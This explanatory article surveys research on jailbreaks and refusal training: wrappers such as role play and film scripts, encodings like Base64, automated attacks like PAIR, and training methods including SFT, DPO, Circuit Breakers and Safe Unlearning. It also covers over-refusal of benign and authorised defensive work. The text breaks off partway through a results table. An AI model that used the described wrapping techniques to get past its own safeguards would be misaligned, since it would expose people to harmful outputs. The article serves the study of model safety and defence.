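# Should safety training target the harmful request or the wrapper around it?

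## What a refusal can depend on: the request, the wrapper and the answer

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from text that includes material on fraud, weapons and poisons, so developers train them further to refuse requests for harmful help. The refusal is usually a short apology, sometimes with a reason or a safer suggestion. Users have been finding ways around this training since ChatGPT came out. One of the oldest is to leave the harmful request unchanged but surround it with something else, such as a role for the model to play, a story, or a claim to be doing research. The model then often answers a question it would have refused if asked directly.

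Developers can train a model to detect the harmful request inside a story, to treat the story itself as a warning sign, or to check the answer it is about to write. The choice matters because novelists and teachers put the same kinds of story around harmless requests, and a model that treats the story as a warning sign may refuse those requests too.

### How developers train a model to refuse

After its initial training on raw text, a model only continues text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns it into an assistant by adjusting its weights to make example answers to prompts more probable. For a harmful prompt, the example answer is a refusal. The data can be very simple. The recipe from *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) uses two benign prompts for every harmful one and pairs each harmful prompt with a random choice from twenty stock refusals.

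Preference optimization, usually direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For a harmful prompt, the preferred answer might be a refusal and the rejected one a compliant reply. For a benign prompt, the compliant reply is preferred over the refusal.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader's standards come from human judgements or from another AI's feedback. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI trained o3 with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, where the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

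This kind of refusal training labels the prompt as a whole. If a harmful request inside a film script is labelled "refuse", the example doesn't show which words made refusal right, so the training data may not determine whether the model learns to react to the request or to the script.

### Jailbreaks and their disguises

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, defined a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a prompt P, which the model should refuse, by submitting a modified prompt P′ instead. Much later work follows this definition. Their attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 succeeded on all 32 prompts drawn from the two companies' own safety testing. They proposed two explanations. The model's other training, which rewards following instructions and continuing text plausibly, can override its safety training ("competing objectives"). Or the prompt can be of a kind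 that appeared in pretraining but never in safety training ("mismatched generalization").

The change from P to P′ can be almost anything, and papers often group together changes that pose quite different problems for a model.

A wrapper is text placed around a request without hiding it, so a reader can still point to the harmful part. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy for people who build detectors, lists role play, benign context framing (such as presenting the request as part of academic research) and fictional framing (a joke, a story or an imagined scenario).

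A rewrite changes the wording of the request so that the harmful content looks milder or is no longer explicit. For example, Yuan and colleagues asked o3 a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, using two wordings that asked for the same information and had no story around them. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

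An encoding transforms the request so that the model has to decode it. Common examples are Base64, Morse code and letter-substitution ciphers, and translation into a language with little training data works similarly. Wei and colleagues class both ciphers and synonym swaps as obfuscation, but anyone can still read a sentence after a synonym swap, unlike one encoded in Base64.

These differences affect what a fix would have to do. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) calls it a refusal failure when the model recognizes the harm and still does not refuse. That can plausibly happen with a wrapper, since the model can still read the request. With an encoding, the model may decode the request well enough to answer it without applying what it learned about harmful requests. Even extensive training against wrappers such as film scripts would not obviously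 help with that.

Real attacks mix the types. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt that wraps a harmful request in framing, and illustrates it with a phishing case. The plain request is for a phishing scam script. The disguised version replaces it with a request for a film scene in which a scammer talks a victim into giving up banking details. Both the frame and the wording change, so either could account for a harmful answer.

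### One example in four cells

A cleaner comparison separately varies whether the request is harmful and whether it has a wrapper. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) built a public training set this way, WildJailbreak, with about 262,000 prompts and answers across the four combinations. In a phishing example, the harmful request is for a ready-to-send email that gets a bank's customers to hand over their passwords, and the benign request is for a notice that teaches staff to recognize such emails. Either request can be made plainly or inside a film script in which a character writes the text.

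| | Plain | Inside a film-script frame |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: a phishing email, ready to send | Decline, and offer help with spotting or reporting phishing | Decline to produce a working email; help with the rest of the scene |
| Benign: a phishing-awareness notice | Write the notice | Write the notice, as part of the scene |

The bottom row is easy to get wrong because the notice shares most of its vocabulary with the scam. A model that reacts to words like "password" will wrongly refuse even the plain version. OpenAI (2025) drew a similar line in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The assistant should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use that answer too.

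For the top row, the same version of the Model Spec treats disallowed content that is disguised, such as text written backwards or in cipher, as equivalent to the same content given directly. By that reasoning, a phishing email that a film character types is still a phishing email, since the user can copy and send it. OpenAI has since reorganized the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

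Two complications remain in the top row. A phishing email is not always harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) mentions a security company that wants such emails as synthetic data to train its filters. The example therefore has to state its purpose, which is to collect real customers' passwords. The wrapped harmful cell is also disputable. A film scene can show a scam without including a usable email, and a model that writes such a scene has done nothing wrong, but the model that Han and colleagues trained refused their film scene altogether. Whether a full refusal there is a success or a mistake depends on what one thinks training should aim at.

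### Four candidate targets for training

Safety training can target the harmful request, on the grounds that the harm lies in what the user wants and that harms are easier to list than disguises. *WildTeaming at Scale* sorted its harmful prompts into 13 risk categories and found 5,688 distinct clusters of jailbreak tactics in real chat logs, though the two counts differ in level of detail, so the contrast is only suggestive. A model that reacts to the request should also not refuse benign requests that are wrapped. But the harmful request is hard to isolate in training, and a model may learn to react to alarming words instead. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tries to correct this with 18 types of harmless prompt that sound dangerous, including words with two meanings and dark themes presented openly as fiction. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the cues that a model could have learned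 from its harmful training prompts and builds benign prompts around them. In its experiments, 248 such prompts gave a better balance between safety and needless refusal than about 22,000 generic ones. Encodings are a further problem, because a model has to decode the request before it can react to it.

Targeting the wrapper has some advantages. Few honest users tell a model to ignore its instructions, so an attempt to do so is evidence about intent, and some wrappers remain visible when the payload is in code. A developer who believes that wrappers fall into a manageable number of families, as the seven in *Guarding the Guardrails* might suggest, can hope to cover them all. But people also use chatbots for ordinary role play and fiction. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The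 paper's remedy was to train the model on its non-refusing answers to those prompts.

Han and colleagues favour a third target, invariance, and regard a jailbreak as a failure of it. Since the model already refuses the plain request, they think training should make it respond to the disguised version as though the added material were absent. Developers then don't have to define harm again or write example refusals, because the model's own behaviour on the plain prompt supplies the standard. But any mistake on the plain prompt carries over to the wrapped one, and sometimes context should change the answer. The shopkeeper and the shoplifter ask for overlapping information, and a developer who paired their questions as "the same request with and without a frame" would wrongly teach the model to treat them alike.

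The last candidate is the harmful answer. Yuan and colleagues argue for it on the ground that many requests, especially in biology and computer security, are neither clearly innocent nor clearly malicious, while a given answer can still be too detailed to be safe. Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores each answer for safety, *s*, and for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product:

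$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here is how this works on the film-script prompt, with invented numbers. A scene that contains a working phishing email has *s* = 0 and scores 0, however well written it is. A bare "I can't help with that" is perfectly safe (*s* = 1) but barely helpful (*h* = 0.2), so it scores 0.2. A scene that shows the victim's growing doubts and leaves out the email might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.8, and so score 0.8. Training therefore pushes towards the third reply, the one in the table. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that also treats safety as a property of the output.

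Yuan and colleagues' training still depends partly on the request. Both of their graders receive the prompt as well as the answer, and their policy requires a refusal when the user says they want to do harm, even if the information is otherwise allowed. More generally, a developer can train for several of these targets at once.

A model can learn to react to the request, to respond the same way with and without the wrapper, or to avoid the harmful answer. Models that have properly learned any one of these will behave nearly alike in the four cells. They won't write the phishing email in the top row, and they will write the notice in the bottom row. Only a model that reacts to the wrapper clearly differs, because it refuses the wrapped notice. Telling the other three apart requires harder cases, such as encodings, rewrites and requests with both good and bad uses.

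### Two metrics, and why neither is enough

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully under a given attack. Some papers report the complement, so a "defense win rate" of 99% means an attack success rate of 1%. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

Attack success rates depend on how a study decides which answers count as harmful. Early studies counted any reply that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that rule, the film scene with no usable email is a successful attack. Most studies now use an automatic judge, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels and found large differences between the judges. On a set of 330 replies that contained no outright refusals, one widely used judge had a precision of 64.7%, so about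 a third of the successes it reported were not successes according to the human labels. Such errors inflate attack success rates, and small differences between papers that used different judges mean little.

A larger problem, even with a perfect judge, is that a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also report over-refusal. The training in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) cut the average success rate of six attacks from 70.6% to 8.8%, but raised over-refusal of harmless questions that sound dangerous from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 borderline harmless examples to the training data brought over-refusal back to 18.0% but made the model slightly less safe.

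A model that refuses every wrapped request and no others would write the phishing email for anyone who asked directly. It would still score perfectly against wrapper attacks, because their success rate would be zero. It would also score perfectly on an over-refusal test made up of plain questions, as many are, because it would refuse none of them.

*WildTeaming at Scale* came close to building this model. It fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instruction data plus different parts of WildJailbreak, and tested each version in all four cells.

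| Safety data added | Plain harmful: answered | Wrapped harmful: answered | Plain benign: refused | Wrapped benign: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Wrapped harmful prompts only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

The model in the middle row looks slightly better than the one in the bottom row on both wrapped harmful prompts and plain benign prompts. But it refused 137 of the 250 wrapped benign prompts and answered 32.1% of the plain harmful ones, as the outer columns show. The plain and wrapped prompts came from different test sets, so the 32.1% for plain harmful prompts and the 1.0% for wrapped ones are not results for the same requests with and without a wrapper. The test wrappers also came from the same generator as the training wrappers. Still, a model that reacted mainly to harmful content would be unlikely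 to produce that row, and readers of a paper that reported only the two middle columns would not have seen the problem.

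## What the training data allow a model to learn

Wei and colleagues' two explanations for jailbreaks cover different disguises. One of them, competing objectives, mainly explains wrappers. A role-play prompt usually comes with instructions, such as staying in character or never apologizing, and a model trained to follow instructions has to break them to refuse. In their 2023 tests, GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful prompts when told to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase, but only 6% when told to begin with a plain greeting. It answered 25% when given rules that forbade the usual wording of a refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. The harmful requests were the same throughout, so the instructions around them caused the differences. Pretraining also makes refusal less likely, because text that starts enthusiastically rarely turns into a refusal. *The Struggle Between Continuation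 and Refusal* (2026) reports the same tension between continuing a text and declining, based on an analysis of how models process such prompts.

Mismatched generalization mainly explains encodings, though it also covers rewrites. GPT-4 learned Base64 in pretraining, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests written that way. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful prompts. The weaker GPT-3.5 answered 3%, but only because it could seldom understand the text. A more capable model can therefore have more gaps in its safety training. An unfamiliar wrapper could work both because it carries instructions to comply and because it looks unlike anything in the safety data.

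The two explanations differ on whether the model notices the harm. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, asked eight models for help with research misconduct, in wording that ranged from open to covert. When asked directly whether the most covert requests involved misconduct, the models said yes 91% of the time, but when told to carry them out, they refused only about a third. That looks like competing objectives, but the 91% overstates how well the models recognise misconduct, because they also labelled about a quarter of the benign requests as misconduct. Their answers in a separate conversation also don't show what they notice while doing the task. In another test, turning an instruction into a question about whether the act was acceptable raised refusals from 52% to 88%. This may be because instructions push models to comply, although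 "no" is also a natural answer to such a question.

### A rule with two weights

A toy rule shows how training data can leave the response to wrappers open. Suppose a model refuses whenever

$$a \cdot h + b \cdot w > c$$

Here *h* is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if not, and *w* is 1 if there is a wrapper and 0 if not. The weights *a* and *b* set how much *h* and *w* count towards refusal, and *c* is the threshold.

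Let *a* = 3 and *c* = 1.5. The model correctly refuses a plain harmful request, which scores 3, and correctly answers a plain benign request, which scores 0. Because *w* is 0 in both cases, these decisions would be the same for any value of *b*, so a developer who trains and tests only on plain requests learns nothing about *b*.

If *b* is −2, a wrapped harmful request scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the model answers it. If *b* is +2, a wrapped benign request scores 2 and the model refuses it. The rule gets all four cells right only if *b* is above −1.5 and no higher than 1.5. Wrapped harmful examples in the training data keep *b* above the lower limit, and wrapped benign examples keep it from exceeding the upper one.

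In practice, training can change *a* and *c* as well. Then leaving out any one of the four cells allows a rule that fits the other three perfectly and fails on the missing one:

| Cell missing from training | A rule that fits the other three | What it does in the missing cell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped harmful | *a* = 3, *b* = −2, *c* = 1.5 | Answers (score 1) |
| Wrapped benign | *a* = 3, *b* = 2, *c* = 1.5 | Refuses (score 2) |
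| Plain harmful | *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 1.5 | Answers (score 1) |
| Plain benign | *a* = 3, *b* = −2, *c* = −1 | Refuses (score 0) |

The last error is unlikely in practice, since ordinary instruction data contain plenty of plain benign requests. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, the model whose only safety data were wrapped harmful prompts did badly on the two kinds of prompt missing from those data, plain harmful and wrapped benign. A rule with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2 would behave much like that model.

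Competing objectives give a reason to expect a negative *b* by default, because many wrappers push towards compliance. When the wrapper is an encoding, the request is still harmful, but the model may read *h* as 0, so the size of *a* no longer matters. Under this rule, the model would refuse the encoded request only if *b* were above 1.5, and it would then also refuse a harmless puzzle written in the same cipher.

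Unlike the toy rule, a real model has to work out *h* from the words and handle many kinds of wrapper. If each kind had its own weight, training on film scripts would determine the weight for film scripts but not the one for fake research projects. If the model treats all wrappers as one thing, training on a few kinds might be enough. The toy rule doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth.

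### Why training tends to pick the easy cue

When several rules fit the training data equally well, neural networks often learn the one that uses the simplest cue, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with artificial data in which one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label. Scrambling all 249 complex features did not affect the trained network's accuracy, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. Networks trained on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph likewise used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

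Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defined simplicity bias and established it for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended the proof to classes that no straight boundary can separate. It also hypothesized that training a network to a very small error strengthens the bias.

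For refusal training, this suggests that a model will rely on whatever surface cue separates the harmful examples from the benign ones. If every harmful example is a plain request with no wrapper, the easy cue may be a word like "password". If only the harmful examples use role-play frames, the easy cue is the frame.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, argue that safety training is unusually prone to this because refusals are so alike. Their simplified model predicts the answer from two inputs, the user's intent *C* and a surface cue *S*:

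$$\hat{Y} = \theta_C C + \theta_S S$$

Training changes the weight on intent, θ_C, in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by *C*. The cue varies little from one harmful prompt to the next, so training fits its weight first. In mathematics, the right answers differ too much for the cue to predict them, so the error stays large and the model has to learn the harder input. If the right answer is always the same refusal, the cue is enough to predict it, so the error falls almost to zero and the model stops learning about intent.

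This derivation, which Liu and colleagues call heuristic, leaves out benign prompts. Once the data include harmless requests with the same alarming words, the cue no longer predicts the answer and the error returns. They found this when they added such requests to the reinforcement learning of a 7-billion-parameter model, and average over-refusal fell from 74.3% to 28.7%. But blocking this easy cue seems to have made the model depend more on another, the standard chat formatting. Removing that formatting now lowered the share of harmful requests the model resisted by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 6.5 before.

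The answers in the training data can supply cues too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated the refusal statement in safety-training answers from the reasons given for it, and found that the statement itself contributes to false refusals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the data for guard models, the separate classifiers that screen answers. Among answers to harmful prompts, those with refusal phrases were almost always labeled "unharmful", so the data had hardly any examples of answers that apologize and then help anyway. Adding a refusal phrase to a harmful answer could get it past the guard.

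It is less clear how far simplicity bias applies to large language models. The proofs concern small networks trained from scratch. A language model's pretraining data include text about fraud and poison, and if the model has already learned a usable representation of harm, harm may be an easy cue for it as well. The bias would still favour the easiest cue, but that cue might be the harm in the request rather than the wrapper.

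### The case for reacting to the request

The main argument for targeting the request is that a developer can't list every wrapper. Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods and found that combinations of simple ones worked best. There are 4,060 ways to combine three methods out of 30, though not every combination would make sense, and users keep inventing new stories.

Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and it blocked nearly all of the role-play attacks, including some that worked on GPT-4. But an attack that combined other techniques, including Base64, still succeeded on 84% of the harmful prompts. Claude also failed to answer a harmless question inside two of the four role-play wrappers. One question is weak evidence, but a *b* set too high would produce this kind of failure, and novelists would get the same refusals.

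Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, turned the difficulty with wrappers into a theorem. They split a prompt into a concept, meaning the information the user wants, and a query, meaning the text that asks for it. The attacker may change only the query. For a harmful concept, the attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

$$1 - \gamma_s \, (1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon))$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which runs from 0 to 1. Its argument, *a*ε, grows with the distance ε that a new query can shift the model's probabilities over possible answers, and with the share of those answers that are harmful. Su and colleagues expect that share to be large, because there are many ways to write a harmful answer and developers can add only a limited number of safe ones. Both Φ and the attacker's chance of success are then close to 1.

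Safety training enters the formula through the other factor, γs, which measures how tightly training has concentrated the model in the region so safe that no permitted change of query can lead out of it. If the model is concentrated tightly enough, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but not impossible. Su and colleagues call jailbreaks unavoidable, but they show this only for models that safety training has not concentrated too tightly in that region.

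The theorem doesn't favour one training target over another, but the paper's remedy starts from the request. Preference training normally penalizes a model for drifting from an earlier version, which still gives some harmful answers. For harmful prompts only, the remedy instead compares the model with the earlier version as it would respond after a safety reminder. This lowered the average attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, from 42.0% to 37.0%. Applying the reminder to all prompts made safety worse, so the method needs a person or a model, in this case GPT-3.5, to identify which requests are harmful.

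### When a wrapper is evidence

Developers can't list all the harms either. A category such as fraud contains any number of specific requests, and new technology creates more. Some requests are also impossible to classify from their wording. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a Scale Labs study, used 2,390 real examples from a college network-defense competition and found that models refused authorized defensive tasks whose wording resembled that of an attack. An attacker and a defender may both ask how a piece of malware spreads, and a model that looks only at the request has to treat them alike.

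In such cases a wrapper might help the model tell them apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain wrapper appears in 40% of malicious prompts and 4% of benign ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing it multiplies the odds of malice by ten:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{0.40}{0.04}$$

| Request | Suspicion before the wrapper | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly innocent, such as a recipe | 0.01% | 0.1% |
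| Ambiguous, such as how some malware spreads | 2% | 17% |
| Clearly harmful, such as a working phishing email | 95% | 99.5% |

The wrapper matters most for the ambiguous request, where it raises the odds of harmful intent from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17%. The recipe request is still almost certainly innocent, and the model should have refused the phishing email even without the wrapper.

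Whether a 17% chance of malice justifies a refusal depends on how much harm an answer could do. A model that refuses only when malice is more likely than not would still answer. The wrapper would change its decision only for requests that had between about a 9% and 50% chance of malice without the wrapper. For information that could kill many people, a developer might set the limit at 10%, and the wrapper would then change the decision for requests that started between about 1% and 10%. This supports treating a wrapper as some evidence of malice, but not enough to cause a refusal when the request is clearly innocent.

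The factor of ten can vary with the site, the date and the kind of request. On a site for fiction writers, 40% of benign prompts might have the same frame, which would then be no evidence of an attack. The frame also becomes weaker evidence once attackers learn that it raises suspicion and switch to another, but a model trained on last year's attacks would still treat novelists who use it as suspect. The calculation also assumes that the wrapper is equally strong evidence for every kind of request, but a fictional frame around a question about poisons might only mean that the user writes crime novels.

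### When context should change the answer

The case for ignoring the wrapper assumes that a request means the same thing with and without it. Su and colleagues explicitly assume that the concept alone determines the set of possible answers, and that the query only changes how likely each one is. If a query does change the set, they say, part of that query belongs to the concept. This makes the assumption nearly true by definition, but a developer still has to decide which words around a request belong to the concept. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that whether a concept is harmful depends on cultural, legal and social context.

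*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) showed annotators harmful-looking queries with descriptions of the situation, and found that the situation strongly influenced whether they judged an answer safe. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's description of the dataset, each of the 450 queries comes with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each combination. Models from 2024 agreed with the majority of annotators 78% to 89% of the time. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches for commercial models in the safe contexts, where refusing is a mistake.

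Context can also make an innocent request riskier. Advice on fasting may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Safe for Whom?*, point out that in health and finance the harm from advice depends on the person receiving it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* similarly argues for judging safety against each user's profile. A model trained to disregard everything around a question would miss these dangers.

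The annotators in CASE-Bench could take the context as given, but a chatbot usually has only the user's word for it, and anyone can claim to be a nurse. Some contexts change what a useful answer contains. According to aiXamine, XSTest, a test of over-refusal, includes questions such as how to steal a car in a video game. A good answer to that is no use to a real thief, so the model doesn't need to trust the user. A claimed profession leaves the answer the same and changes only its likely use. The claim deserves more weight the harder it is to fake and the less damage a liar could do with the answer. Other frames, like the film script around the phishing email, change nothing that matters, and the model can ignore them.

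This is also a limit of the toy rule, which can only add or subtract points for a wrapper. The video game makes the theft harmless, so the model has to work out *h* from the whole prompt. Consistency training, which aims at the invariance that Han and colleagues favour, has to exclude such cases. They built their jailbreak pairs from 100 HarmBench requests that were already harmful, and assumed that rewording them did not change the intent.

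Automatic judges have trouble with context too. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 of them and found that they could learn from new information but seldom changed their verdict when the context contradicted their prior view. Such a judge may mark a model down for correctly answering an alarming question in a harmless setting, and training on its scores would teach the model to ignore context.

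## Experiments that train on plain harmful requests and test on disguised ones

Under the toy rule, training on plain requests does not constrain *b*, the weight on the wrapper. A real model already has some value of *b* from earlier training, and learning to refuse more plain requests may or may not change it. Several groups have studied this by fine-tuning models on harmful requests without jailbreaks and then testing them on disguised ones.

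### Three ways to use a hundred plain requests

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024, revised 2025), Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, on 100 requests from HarmBench and held back another 100 for testing. For each training request, they collected a refusal from GPT-4o and a harmful answer from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3. They added 1,000 ordinary dialogues from UltraChat, a public collection, to keep the models useful. They trained the models with several losses (a loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce).

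SFT uses only the refusals and the ordinary dialogues:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\alpha \log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful request}) - \log P(\text{helpful answer} \mid \text{benign request})$$

The number α sets how much the refusals count. Nothing in this loss directly penalizes the harmful answer.

Circuit Breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), works on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text. Training runs the same harmful answer through the original model and the new one and compares the two sets of activations, *r*old and *r*new. It does the same with ordinary dialogues, whose activations are *q*old and *q*new:

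$$L_{\text{CB}} = \alpha \max\big(0, \cos(r_{\text{old}}, r_{\text{new}})\big) + \lVert q_{\text{old}} - q_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the activations for harmful answers away from the original model's, and the second keeps the activations for ordinary dialogue where they were. A model trained this way often writes gibberish when it would otherwise have written something harmful.

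Safe Unlearning keeps both parts of the SFT loss and adds a term that makes the harmful answer less likely:

$$L_{\text{unlearn}} = \log(1 + \rho^{\beta}), \qquad \rho = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request})}$$

ρ starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so the pressure to suppress that answer further fades. With β = 1, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely gets only about a fiftieth of the original pressure, which limits the damage to the rest of the model. Since this method includes the whole SFT loss, comparing it with SFT nearly isolates the effect of suppressing the harmful answer.

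### Results on unseen requests

Zhang and colleagues tested each model on the 100 unseen requests, both plain and inside ten hand-written jailbreak prompts. Four of these prompts use role play, two supposedly switch on an unrestricted mode, two constrain the reply or give the request a harmless-looking format, and two restructure the request, for example by splitting it into parts. Most of them are wrappers in the sense used here. The researchers also ran PAIR, an automated attack in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt based on the target's replies. The first three columns below show attack success rates, and the last shows refusals of harmless but alarming questions from XSTest.

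| Training | Plain | Ten jailbreak prompts | PAIR | XSTest: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dialogues only | 25.0% | 67.8% | 80.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 17.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama, Circuit Breakers | 0% | 3.9% | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Llama, Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 15.0% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, dialogues only | 67.0% | 74.2% | 73.0% | 2.8% |
| Mistral, SFT | 34.0% | 27.3% | 65.0% | 5.6% |
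| Mistral, Circuit Breakers | 0% | 7.4% | 19.0% | 10.0% |
| Mistral, Safe Unlearning | 1.0% | 1.7% | 26.0% | 7.2% |

The two methods that act on the harmful answer brought the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks close to zero, although neither used any hand-written jailbreaks in this training. Safe Unlearning did the same for three sizes of another model, Qwen2.5. On the largest, with 32 billion parameters, SFT cut the success rate from 42.7% to 22.9%, and Safe Unlearning cut it to 0.2%.

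SFT looks much worse, especially on Llama, but the 54.3% is weak evidence that plain refusals fail to carry over to wrappers, because Llama had barely learned the plain refusals. The SFT version still gave harmful answers to its own undisguised training requests 16% of the time, compared with 20% for the version without safety data. Mistral learned more, and wrappers no longer helped the attacker, whose success rate was 27.3% with them and 34.0% without.

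Safe Unlearning's 0.8% on Llama came with a rise in over-refusal from 4.0% to 29.6%, so some of its apparent robustness may come from refusing more often in general. That explanation is less likely for Circuit Breakers, which reached 3.9% with only 5.2% over-refusal on the same model.

PAIR remained harder to stop. Zhang and colleagues traced many of its successes to open-ended requests, such as requests for persuasive articles supporting a hateful or false claim. Two sets of instructions for the same weapon share many steps, but two propaganda articles may share almost nothing, so suppressing one does little to suppress the other. This fits the theorem by Su and colleagues that an attacker does better when more of the possible answers are harmful. But PAIR also adapts to each model, unlike the ten fixed prompts, so the kind of request may not fully explain its success.

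### Why suppressing the answer may transfer better

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that jailbreaks change the question much more than they change the answer. When they plotted the model's activations for harmful questions, the plain versions formed one cluster and the jailbroken versions formed others. A model that has learned to refuse inputs in the first cluster may not recognize the rest. But instructions for theft read much the same whether the user asked for them directly or through a story.

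Harmful answers on different topics also share steps, such as using a false identity, and stock openings that promise a plan. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave very low probabilities to specific harmful steps that had never appeared in its training data. But when Zou and colleagues trained Circuit Breakers on one category of harm at a time, protection in other categories depended on how close they were to the training category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities transferred better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. A developer who uses these methods can worry less about listing disguises but still has to cover the range of harmful answers.

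SFT left harmful answers almost as likely as before, while Safe Unlearning made them far less likely. Perplexity measures how likely a model is to produce a given text, and lower values mean more likely. A value of 2 means that the model gives each next word a probability of about one half, on average. For harmful answers to the unseen requests, Llama's perplexity was 1.71 without safety training, 1.74 after SFT, and about 589,000 after Safe Unlearning. When an attacker wrote the first words of a harmful reply and let the model continue, the SFT version complied 88% of the time, and the Circuit Breakers and Safe Unlearning versions never did.

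DPO provides a useful check because it can suppress the harmful answer more or less strongly with the same data. A smaller β in its loss makes training push the refusal and the harmful answer further apart. On Llama, the model trained with a large β still answered 24.1% of the unseen requests inside the ten jailbreak prompts, while the one trained with a small β answered 0.2%. However, over-refusal rose from 8.8% to 35.6%, so the small-β model may also have become more cautious in general.

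The plots are weaker evidence than these results. Zhang and colleagues removed the question before plotting each answer, so the clusters show that the model represents harmful answers similarly on their own, but not that it does so when a role-play prompt is in the context.

SFT and these methods also don't divide neatly into training on the request and training on the answer. After Safe Unlearning, the probability of an innocuous opening such as "Here are some ways" fell from 0.23 to almost zero for an unseen harmful request, while the probability of a similar opening for a question about business etiquette stayed above 0.92. The model had written nothing harmful at that point, so it must have been reacting to the request. Zou and colleagues' original version of Circuit Breakers applies its rerouting loss to the user's text as well as the answer.

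### A second SFT experiment with a different result

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses SFT and DPO as baselines for its method, which couples a model's internal signals for harm and refusal. The SFT training data combined UltraChat dialogues with the harmful prompts from Zou and colleagues' public training set, each paired with a refusal.

That set appears to contain only plain requests. Zou and colleagues made it by asking an uncensored language model for "short harmful queries" and matching answers, and *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) describes it as 4,994 short harmful requests on 48 topics. Chua and colleagues checked that the set did not contain their test prompts. But they trained their Circuit Breakers baseline on wrapped harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, so that baseline belongs with experiments on known wrappers.

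They tested four attacks. DeepInception places the request inside nested fiction, PAP rewrites it with persuasive arguments, and PAIR is the automated rewriting attack described above. CodeAttack, the only encoding of the four, hides the request in a code-completion task. A judge model rated each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the harmfulness scores below are average ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. A score of 0.455 therefore means an average rating of 2.8, not that the model complied with 45.5% of requests.

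| Model | DeepInception | PAP | PAIR | CodeAttack | XSTest: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.245 | 0.655 | 0.470 | 0.350 | 0.109 |
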